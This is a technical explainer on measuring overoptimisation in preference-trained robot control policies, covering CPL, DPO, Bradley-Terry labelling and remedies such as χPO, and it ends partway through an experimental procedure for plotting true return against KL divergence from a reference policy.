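# Measuring overoptimisation in preference-trained control policies against ground-truth environment returns

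## Control policies, preference labels and the true return

A control policy is a rule that picks a machine's next action based on its current state. The rule is now usually a neural network, and the machine is often a robot arm or a walking robot, real or simulated. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, a formula called the reward function scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing the reward function is often the hard part, because reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes and few people could write a reward for good driving or careful cooking that has none.

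Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward formula with comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm learns from hundreds or thousands of these choices. Developers used the same idea, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots. The comparisons are only indirect evidence of what the person wants, so a policy can fit them more and more closely while its behaviour gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

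Detecting overoptimisation requires a measure of how good the policy's behaviour really is. One way to get this is to train in a simulator that already has a reward function. A program uses that function to compare behaviours and produce the preference labels, but the training algorithm has no access to the function itself. The experimenter can then score the policy by the true reward at any point in training.

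### The task: an arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen et al., 2019) contains 50 table-top tasks for one simulated robot arm. One of them, opening a drawer, is a convenient example. Mathematically, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP) with six parts. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025), a later overhaul of the same software, gives most of the details.

- **States.** A state is a list of 39 numbers: where the gripper is, how wide it is open, where the drawer is and how it is turned, the same readings one step earlier, and the goal position. Slots for a second object hold zeros.
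- **Actions.** An action is four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper fingers.
- **Transition probabilities**, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here the physics engine MuJoCo works out the next state.
- **A distribution over starting states.** The drawer can stand in a different place each time.
- **A reward function**, $r(s, a)$. It pays between 0 and 10 per step, and 10 means that the arm has solved the task.
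- **A discount factor**, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes a later reward count for less than the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no memory of what came before.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, which lasted up to 500 steps in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the quality of a policy is its average return:

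$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The *gold return* is this total under the simulator's own reward function, which the experimenter uses for scoring but hides from training. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an arm that opens the drawer by step 100 and keeps it open for the remaining 400 steps earns at least 4,000 of a possible 5,000.

Meta-World results have two problems that arise even without preference labels. First, McLean and colleagues found that the benchmark has used two different reward functions, without clear documentation of the change. In the pick-and-place task, the older function gives about 1,200 per step on success and the newer one gives 10, so a gold return means little unless the author names the version. Second, many results are success rates rather than returns. Yu and colleagues score policies this way because a reward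 total does not directly show whether the arm completed the task. Success typically means that the object ended up within a few centimetres of its goal. An arm that opens the drawer at once and one that fumbles for 400 steps first can both count as successes, so the success rate can stay flat while the gold return falls.

The other common test-bed is a simulated walker, a two-dimensional, two-legged figure with seven body parts and six hinges that must walk forwards. *D4RL* (2020) supplies recorded walker behaviour of varying quality, so researchers can train policies without running the simulator. Papers that use it usually rescale the gold return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists the walker's raw returns as 1.63 for the random policy and 4,592.3 for the expert, so a raw return of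 2,300 scores about 50.

### How a program compares two segments

Preferences usually compare segments, which are short stretches of consecutive states and actions, $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k)$, rather than whole episodes. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses segments of 64 steps. Short segments are easier for a person to judge and yield more comparisons from the same amount of footage.

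Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Give each segment a score $u$. The probability that a labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

The probability that the labeller prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one drawer segment scores 122 and another scores 120, the labeller prefers the first with probability 0.88. Scores of 22 and 20 also give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

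*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based training, multiplies the scores by a "rationality constant" $\beta$ that sets how noisy the simulated labeller is. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same pair gives a probability of only 0.55. At $\beta = 0$ every label is a coin flip, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity the labeller always prefers the segment with the higher score. A 64-step segment with rewards between 0 and 10 can total anything from 0 to 640, so two randomly chosen segments can easily differ by tens of points, which makes the labels nearly error-free at $\beta = 1$. To imitate a person a little more closely, the labeller can also flip 10% of its answers, declare ties, skip pairs in which both segments are poor, or give more weight to the last steps of each segment.

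The simplest score is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. A program that labels this way sums the simulator's rewards over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead. It needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the return that an optimal policy would expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the same thing, except that the first action is $a$, whether or not $a$ is a good idea. The gap between them is what the action costs, and regret adds up the gaps:

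$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

An optimal action has a gap of zero. A program that labels by regret picks the segment with the smaller total, or puts minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula as the score. (The quantity $Q^* - V^*$ has its own name, the optimal advantage, so minus the regret is a sum of advantages.)

Partial return and regret differ most clearly when rewards are sparse. Suppose that the drawer task gives a reward of 1 on the step that opens the drawer and 0 on every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the arm starts five steps from success. In one segment it moves two steps closer, so three remain; in the other it moves two steps away, so seven remain. Both partial returns are zero, so the program cannot rank the segments. From the start, an optimal arm would open the drawer on the fifth step, for a discounted return of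 $0.9^4 = 0.66$. The direct segment keeps this return achievable, so its regret is 0. After the detour, the earliest possible success is on the ninth step, for a return of $0.9^8 = 0.43$, so the regret is 0.23.

| Reward function | Segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on opening the drawer, $\gamma = 0.9$ | two steps closer | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on opening the drawer, $\gamma = 0.9$ | two steps away | 0 | 0.23 |
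| −1 per step until the drawer opens, $\gamma = 1$ | two steps closer | −2 | 0 |
| −1 per step until the drawer opens, $\gamma = 1$ | two steps away | −2 | 4 |

The lower half of the table adapts an example from Knox and colleagues, in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the task is done. The partial returns tie again, and the regret gap is now 4. If the program adds Bradley-Terry noise, a gap of 4 produces the right label 98% of the time, and a gap of 0.23 only 56% of the time. In the sparse version, regret also ties if both the discount and the time limit are removed, because an optimal arm eventually opens the drawer from either position and collects the same reward of 1.

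Meta-World's standard reward hides much of this problem because it already increases as the arm approaches and grips the handle. But partial return can also score the worse segment higher, instead of tying the two. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, which has lost no reward so far, over the second, which has lost a little, while regret favours the second. The two scores are guaranteed to give the same labels only if both segments start in the same state, both run to the end of an episode, and transitions are deterministic.

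Regret labels require someone to solve the task before labelling it. Hejna and colleagues trained a separate policy on the true reward until it succeeded every time, and took $Q^*$ from that policy's estimates. Their labels are therefore approximate, whereas a partial-return label only requires adding up the segment's rewards. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) score a segment by its rewards plus an estimate of the return that the policy shown in the segment would get from the last state onwards. In their robot experiments, they take this estimate from the rest of the recorded run. This method doesn't need an optimal policy, and it still gives a higher score to a segment that ends closer to the goal.

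The choice of label affects how to interpret a falling gold return. If the program labelled by partial return, some of the fall may come from labels that favour behaviour that scores well over 64 steps rather than over 500.

### Two ways to train on the labels

The older method uses a reward model, a second neural network that estimates the reward of each state and action. Lee and colleagues describe training that alternates between two steps. One step fits the reward model so that the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model's reward totals as scores, predicts the labels as well as possible. The other runs ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model in place of the missing reward function.

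The newer route drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made this approach popular for language models, and Hejna and colleagues' method extends it to control. When a policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability. The log-probability can therefore replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives a contrastive preference loss that raises the log-probability of preferred segments relative to rejected ones, and only the policy needs training. In their image-based experiments, the policy had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for a reward-model method that also had to learn two value functions.

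This second route, which may be called reward-free preference training, often uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the policy never acts in the simulator during training. But Assmus and colleagues collect new behaviour and new labels after every round of updates.

With a reward model, one can measure overoptimisation by plotting the predicted reward next to the gold return and looking for the point where they diverge. Reward-free training provides the preference loss and an *implicit reward* that one can calculate from the policy's log-probabilities, but no separate model of what the labeller wanted.

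### The reference policy

Preference training usually starts from a reference policy that imitates a dataset. Hejna and colleagues, for example, recorded 2,500 episodes per task from policies with success rates of around 50%, then trained a network to reproduce the recorded actions (behaviour cloning) before starting preference training.

The reference policy gives training a competent start, and in many methods it is also an anchor. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective for the reward-model route:

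$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(s, a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This $\beta$ is a different constant from the labeller's. A large value keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to increase the learned reward. The penalty is used because the labels and recorded data are most informative about behaviour that resembles the reference, so there is less evidence that the learned reward is right as the policy moves further away.

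Not every reward-free method includes such a penalty. The basic form of Hejna and colleagues' loss has no reference policy, and they add a different term that favours actions in the dataset. An experimenter can still measure the distance afterwards if someone saved the starting policy. Papers also differ in what they mean by "reference policy". In Assmus and colleagues' algorithm it is the latest snapshot, which they replace after every round, and the first one in their robot experiments is a random network. Distance from a snapshot that keeps changing is a poor measure of how far training has moved the policy overall.

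### Overoptimisation and the curve that would show it

Overoptimisation is further training that improves the training objective while the gold return falls. If the gold return falls and the preference loss also gets worse, the optimiser is broken, which is a different and more ordinary problem. If the gold return levels off and stays there, more training is wasteful, but it isn't overoptimisation.

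Overoptimisation can be shown by plotting gold return against the policy's distance from the reference policy, typically measured as KL divergence. The curve starts at the reference policy's own return. As training moves the policy away, the return rises at first, because the preferences carry information about the task, then peaks and declines. With made-up numbers, a cloned drawer policy might begin at 2,000, climb to 3,400 and fall to 1,500. The preference loss improves throughout, so someone who watched only the loss would keep training past the peak. The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao and colleagues' work on language models, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward.

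This curve is easy to draw in a simulator. The experimenter saves the policy at intervals, runs each saved copy for some number of episodes, and averages the total simulator reward per episode. Randomness in the starting positions and the policy adds error to this average, but running more episodes can make the error as small as needed. Knox and colleagues' experiments with artificial labels use the true reward both to generate the preferences and to evaluate the result, but hide it from the algorithm during learning.

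When people provide the preference labels, the reward function behind their choices is not available for grading the policy. Lee and colleagues cite this as a reason for using simulated labellers in their benchmark. Researchers can sensibly show people clips of the trained policy and ask for more comparisons, but this yields more of the same kind of evidence that the policy trained on. It gives a win rate between policies instead of a total return for each, and every point on the curve would need a new round of paid judgements. Running the human-labelled task in a simulator solves only part of the problem. The simulator still has a reward function for the walker, but the benchmark designer chose it, and the person who compared the clips may have preferred a different way of walking.

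Lambert separates overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. He argues that an overoptimised model really has got better at its objective, but the objective was never quite the right one. This distinction is less clear for a policy that learns from scripted labels than for a chatbot trained on human ratings. Scripted labels come from the same reward function that later grades the policy, so rater error cannot explain the overoptimisation. The remaining explanation is the information that a finite set of labels leaves out. The labels cover a small part of the states an arm can reach, compare short stretches of behaviour, and record which segment was better but not by how much.

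## Why the preference loss can improve while the return falls

Because of the form of the loss, many policies fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, including some with a very low gold return.

### Two losses built from log-probabilities

Hejna and colleagues derive their loss from the objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning:

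$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective takes each action with probability $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, an action the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −4.6.

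With $\alpha \log \pi$ in place of each advantage in a regret label's score, the gap between a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$ is

$$d = \alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The contrastive preference learning (CPL) loss is the average of $\log(1 + e^{-d})$ over all comparisons. For a single comparison, the loss is 0.693 when the gap $d$ is 0 and 0.127 when it is 2, and it approaches zero as the gap grows.

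Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers the best policy if there are unlimited labels, the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy class can represent that policy. Real training can violate any of these conditions, and each violation can let the loss improve while the return falls.

DPO replaces the randomness bonus with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. In a one-step problem, where the episode ends after a single action, the best policy is

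$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(s)$. The two actions in a comparison share a state, so the $Z$ terms cancel and the gap becomes

$$d = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}$$

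The DPO loss is again the average of $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

When a task has more than one step, the log-ratio equals an advantage instead of a reward. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the best policy's log-ratios over a segment sum to the segment's rewards plus the rise in optimal value from its first state to the state after its last action. A partial-return label leaves out that rise, so it generally doesn't match these losses exactly.

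### Changes in probability that cost nothing

Both losses depend only on differences between log-probabilities. Hejna and colleagues use this to rewrite CPL as a logistic regression, with the log-probabilities of all state-action pairs collected in one vector. Each comparison is a row of a comparison matrix, with entries $\gamma^t$ for pairs in the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ for pairs in the rejected one, and 0 for everything else. The dot product of the row and the vector gives the gap (times $\alpha$). A change to the vector whose dot product with every row is zero leaves every gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of the comparison matrix.

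The null space is usually very large. One of Hejna and colleagues' datasets has 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments of 64 steps, which is 1.28 million recorded state-action pairs. Ten thousand equations cannot determine 1.28 million numbers, and unrecorded actions don't appear in the equations.

The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so if all the recorded actions in a state become less likely, the lost probability goes to unrecorded ones. The loss doesn't penalise this shift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to DPO and related methods. The reference policy doesn't prevent the shift, because it only subtracts a fixed number from each log-probability.

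An example from Hejna and colleagues, with returns added, shows how much this can lower the return. It has one state and three actions. The data compare only actions 1 and 2, which each win half the time and have a return of 1. Action 3 never appears in the data and has a return of −10.

| Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | CPL loss | CPL loss with bias term | Gold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.714 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
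| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.693 | 1.43 | −7.8 |

The last two policies have the same loss because actions 1 and 2 are equally likely in both. A training run that went from the top row to the bottom row would show overoptimisation, because the loss would improve from 0.714 to 0.693 while the gold return dropped from 1.0 to −7.8.

Hejna and colleagues address this with a bias term, which multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount now makes the gap smaller. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the gap when both actions have probability $p$ is $0.5 \log p$. The loss is then 0.88 for $p = 0.5$ and 1.43 for $p = 0.1$, so the two policies no longer tie, and the better one has the lower loss. But the term favours recorded actions whether or not they are good. If action 3 returned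 +10, the term would steer the policy away from the best action.

The null-space argument assumes that every probability can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, changing the probabilities in one state also changes them in similar states, so the network cannot make every change that would leave the loss the same. The argument proves that bad policies with the lowest possible loss exist, but it doesn't show whether training reaches one.

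### Likelihood displacement

Preference training often makes the preferred behaviour less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Suppose a preferred and a rejected action both start with a log-probability of −2, and training moves them to −3 and −6 respectively. The gap between them grows from 0 to 3, so the loss at a temperature of 1 drops from 0.693 to 0.049. But the combined probability of the two actions falls from 27% to about 5%, and other actions gain the difference.

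Rafailov and colleagues point out that some of the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is expected. Language-model developers usually train the reference policy to imitate these responses, so the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them is roughly minus the forward KL divergence, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This average is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In their language-model runs, quality rose at first as the divergence grew and fell only later, so a falling likelihood doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

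The argument is weaker for a robot policy that imitates a whole dataset, including both good and bad segments. Forward KL then corresponds to the average log-likelihood over all segments. Preferred actions can become more likely as long as the log-likelihood of rejected ones falls by more, so a steady fall in the likelihood of preferred actions is a little more worrying.

To see where the lost probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree-shaped decision problem. The policy picks one of three actions at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three. They tried DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size.

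At KL weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few of them. The DPO runs were noisy, and in some the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. So training does move the policy along the free directions, at least with one preference and a small network. The tree has no reward function, so these runs cannot measure how much return is lost.

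Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) work out which unseen behaviour gains probability in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Their model gives each word a weight and ignores word order. Take a preferred string "a b c" and a rejected string "a b d". Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the weight of "c" and lowers that of "d", so probability moves towards "c c c", which exaggerates the difference between the two strings. The preferred string eventually loses probability too, because it contains "a" and "b" as well as "c".

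Robot policies can exaggerate in the same way. Many output a normal distribution over each number in the action. Suppose the standard deviation is fixed at 0.1 and, in one comparison, moving the hand by 0.2 is preferred to not moving it. At $\alpha = 1$, the gap is $d = 20(\mu - 0.1)$, where $\mu$ is the policy's mean.

| Mean movement $\mu$ | CPL loss | Density at the preferred movement (peak = 1) |
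|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.127 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

The loss keeps improving after the mean has passed the preferred movement. At a mean of 0.5, the policy almost never makes the movement that the labeller liked. The bias term with $\lambda = 0.5$ puts the lowest loss at a mean of 0.4, so it limits the overshoot without removing it. Comparisons in similar states where a large movement loses to a smaller one would also limit the overshoot, so the risk is greatest where the data contain none.

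Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace displacement to the cancellation of $Z$, which leaves no term in the loss for the pair's combined probability. In their example, responses A, B and C start at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label prefers B to A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises C's probability even though C appears in no label. They add a penalty on changes in the combined probability of A and B. The policy can still learn the preference, for instance by moving A to 0.2 and B to 0.5, while C stays at 0.3.

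Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. In one Llama model, most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst token in a response typically fell by around 10. A CPL score adds up 64 log-probabilities, so a single step could dominate a robot segment's score in the same way, but their experiments used only language models and so don't show this.

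### Why clean labels weaken the KL constraint

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller is certain to prefer one segment only if the gap between the scores is infinite. If all the labels for a pair agree, a wider gap therefore always lowers the loss. Reducing the loss on that pair to 0.01 requires a gap of 4.6, and reducing it to 0.001 requires 6.9. With a KL weight of 0.1, the log-ratios in the DPO loss must differ by 46 and 69 nats, respectively.

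Fisch and colleagues prove that when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately, every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite implicit-reward gap, whatever the KL weight. A policy reaches the minimum if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero, even one in a billion. A larger KL weight slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

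Training against a reward model differs because the learned reward is finite, so the KL penalty can balance it. In DPO, the penalty enters only through the formula that converts probabilities into implicit rewards. If those rewards go to infinity, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference.

This is especially likely with scripted labels, because they usually contain few or no errors. Fisch and colleagues assume roughly that each segment appears in only one comparison, and some of Hejna and colleagues' datasets fit that assumption. Others break it by comparing every segment with every other. But a noise-free ranking still contains no contradictions, so a flexible policy can lower the loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected segments in every comparison at once.

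Adding noise to the labeller keeps the gap finite only if it produces contradictory labels that the network cannot fit. If the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2 in 73% of repeated trials, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of about 1. With a single label per pair, a flexible enough network can fit the mistakes as well. In practice, training also slows down as the gap grows, so how far the policy moves depends partly on the number of training steps. An infinite gap need not lower the return, since it may come entirely from avoiding bad actions, but it means that the KL weight cannot be relied on to stop the policy from drifting.

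### A falling return with unlimited data

The failures described so far occur because labels are missing or have too little noise. But Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can lower the true reward even with unlimited noisy labels and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The example has one state and three actions, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy takes each action a third of the time, so every action is well covered. The trained policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. It therefore cannot make action 1 more likely without making action 2, the best one, less likely.

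Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between actions 1 and 3. Action 1 wins 73% of them because its reward is higher by 1. DPO matches that figure when the implicit-reward gap is 1, which means $\theta = 1/\beta$, or 0.1 with a KL weight of 10. The loss on these comparisons improves from 0.693 to 0.582, but the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. The fall is small because a large KL weight keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is the case the proof covers.

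DPO fits the implicit reward mainly to the most common pairs in the dataset, so if most of the comparisons were between actions 1 and 2 instead, it would make $\theta$ negative and raise the reward. Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward model would also raise the reward, because it optimises the average reward directly.

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A constraint limits these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter the best policy. They can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express. The method's guarantee assumes a large KL weight, and the experiments use language models.

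In control, the concern is the restricted policy class. A policy that outputs a single normal distribution cannot favour both going left and going right around an obstacle without also putting probability on the middle. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not remove this limitation.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Fisch and colleagues propose two changes to the training objective. The first uses a reward model only to provide targets, with a squared loss that fits the policy's implicit-reward differences to the model's. Because the targets are finite, the fitted differences are finite too. They prove that this gives the best policy if the true reward is known and the data cover every possible response. The second change adds a forward-KL penalty to DPO to discourage the policy from giving low probability to actions the reference takes. In the three-action example, with a reference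 that splits its choices evenly between actions 1 and 2, the penalty is zero for the good policy and 1.61 nats for the bad one.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak and that a method of this forward-KL type can still fail when the policy class is not convex (a mixture of two allowed policies may not itself be allowed). They use the chi-squared divergence, which, up to a constant, averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own actions, whereas reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. For example, if the reference takes action 3 in 1% of cases and splits the rest evenly between actions 1 and 2, the policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a reverse KL of 3.2 nats but an average ratio of 64.

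The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and clips the gap. χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. In one constructed problem, DPO's shortfall shrinks only like $1/\log n$, even with the best KL weight. Ignoring constants, the shortfall at a million comparisons is 0.001 for χPO and about 0.07 for DPO.

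The guarantee has several conditions:

- The reference policy generated the data, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy class contains the best policy under the new penalty.
- The implicit rewards of any two actions differ by no more than a fixed bound, for every policy in the class.

χPO relies heavily on its bound on implicit rewards. In the three-action example, its loss has the same tie as DPO's, because actions 1 and 2 still have equal ratios. Only the bound rules out the bad policy, whose implicit rewards are too far apart. At a KL weight of 0.5, they differ by 43 under χPO's formula and by 3 under DPO's, so a bound of 22 excludes the policy under χPO's formula but allows it under DPO's. The algorithm's clipping doesn't enforce this bound on action 3, because it acts only on actions in the data.

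The guarantee also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. If a whole 64-step Meta-World segment counted as one response, $R$ could be 640 and the guarantee would be useless. In one language-model test, χPO's win rate still fell from 56.5% after one pass through the data to 48.0% after four, although DPO's fell further, from 55.8% to 38.0%.

Robot datasets often come from a mixture of policies that nobody saved, which makes the condition on the reference policy hard to meet. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into groups and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then rates each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment for scale. A response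 scores well only if every policy gives it a high probability, which tends to remove probability that one policy has moved to an unseen action for no good reason.

The proof for PEPO covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and its bound grows with the number of states and the square of the number of actions. It therefore does not cover a robot arm with continuous positions, which has infinitely many of both. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes without knowledge of how the data were generated.

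### How far the comparisons can take a policy

Even a perfect method can learn only so much from a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate the limit for a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\tau$. The policy sees $M$ comparisons and may move at most $K$ nats of reverse KL from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards. If every response is available every time, its average gain over the reference is at most

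$$\tau \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2M)\}}$$

The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies at most about $\tau\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean, so no use of the data can do better on average. The limit therefore applies to reward-free training as much as to reward models. A constructed example comes within a constant factor of it.

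The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It is 9.9 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 nats for 100,000. This tenfold increase in comparisons raises the maximum gain only from 4.5 to 4.9 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues found that this form fitted their language-model experiments closely.

The formula predicts that the gain levels off once the policy has used up the budget. It doesn't predict a fall, which needs one of the mechanisms above. It also assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other. In control, similar movements from similar positions usually have similar results, so one comparison can be informative about many actions, and the useful budget may be larger. If a response is a whole 500-step episode, 9.9 nats is only about 0.02 nats per step.

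### From one step to many

The CPL derivation and the null-space argument hold for problems of any length, and the tree has three steps, but the results of Fisch, Gopalan, Huang, Barla, Aouad and their colleagues are about one-step problems. Language-model researchers can treat a whole response as one action because adding a word to a text has a predictable result. A robot segment depends on the physics and on where the segment starts, as well as on the robot's actions.

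The counterexamples still apply to control, because a one-step problem is a short control problem, and a method that fails there has no guarantee for control in general. Gopalan and colleagues' example applies directly to CPL, because the reference policy is uniform and cancels out of the loss. The argument about clean labels also applies, since it depends only on the Bradley-Terry loss and a sufficiently flexible policy.

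The guarantees don't carry over easily to control problems. Suppose a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the reference to take each action in a segment. The ratio for the whole segment is about 450 after 64 steps and about $5 \times 10^{20}$ after 500. A chi-squared bound on whole episodes would then be useless. Comparing occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there, avoids multiplying the ratios, but Huang and colleagues leave the extension to general control problems for future work.

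Longer problems also add a source of error. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of taking an action that is not in the data, it has a 99% chance of taking at least one such action in 500 steps. The action may lead to a state that is not in the data either, where the loss does not directly constrain what the policy does next. If one bad movement knocks the drawer handle out of reach, the policy can lose the reward for the rest of the episode.

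Rafailov and colleagues describe a related problem in the training objective, which they offer as an explanation of how a policy can fit its preference data well and still behave badly. In a many-step task, the implicit value of an action includes the estimated value of the next state, which is a soft maximum over all the actions available there, including those absent from the data. Overestimating an unseen action can therefore raise the estimated value of the action before it. A smaller KL weight brings the soft maximum closer to a true maximum, so a single overestimated action has more effect.

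## How to plot true return against distance from the reference policy

The mechanisms described so far explain how the gold return can fall, but an experimenter has to measure when the fall starts on a particular robot task and how large it is.

### The procedure

Hejna and colleagues' Meta-World experiments followed many of the steps below, although they plotted success rate against training time rather than return against distance.

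1. Fix the environment, including the version of the reward function, the range of starting positions and the episode length. The reward should depend only on things the policy can observe. Meta-World hides the goal position by default, so Hejna and colleagues made it visible.
2. Fix the dataset, train the reference policy on it and save a copy. In the main experiments, the networks imitated the data for 200,000 training steps and then learned from preferences for another 300,000, so the reference policy is the network at step 200,000.
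3. Generate the labels once and keep them. Hejna and colleagues compared several ways of estimating regret that are equivalent in theory, and found that they disagreed in practice.
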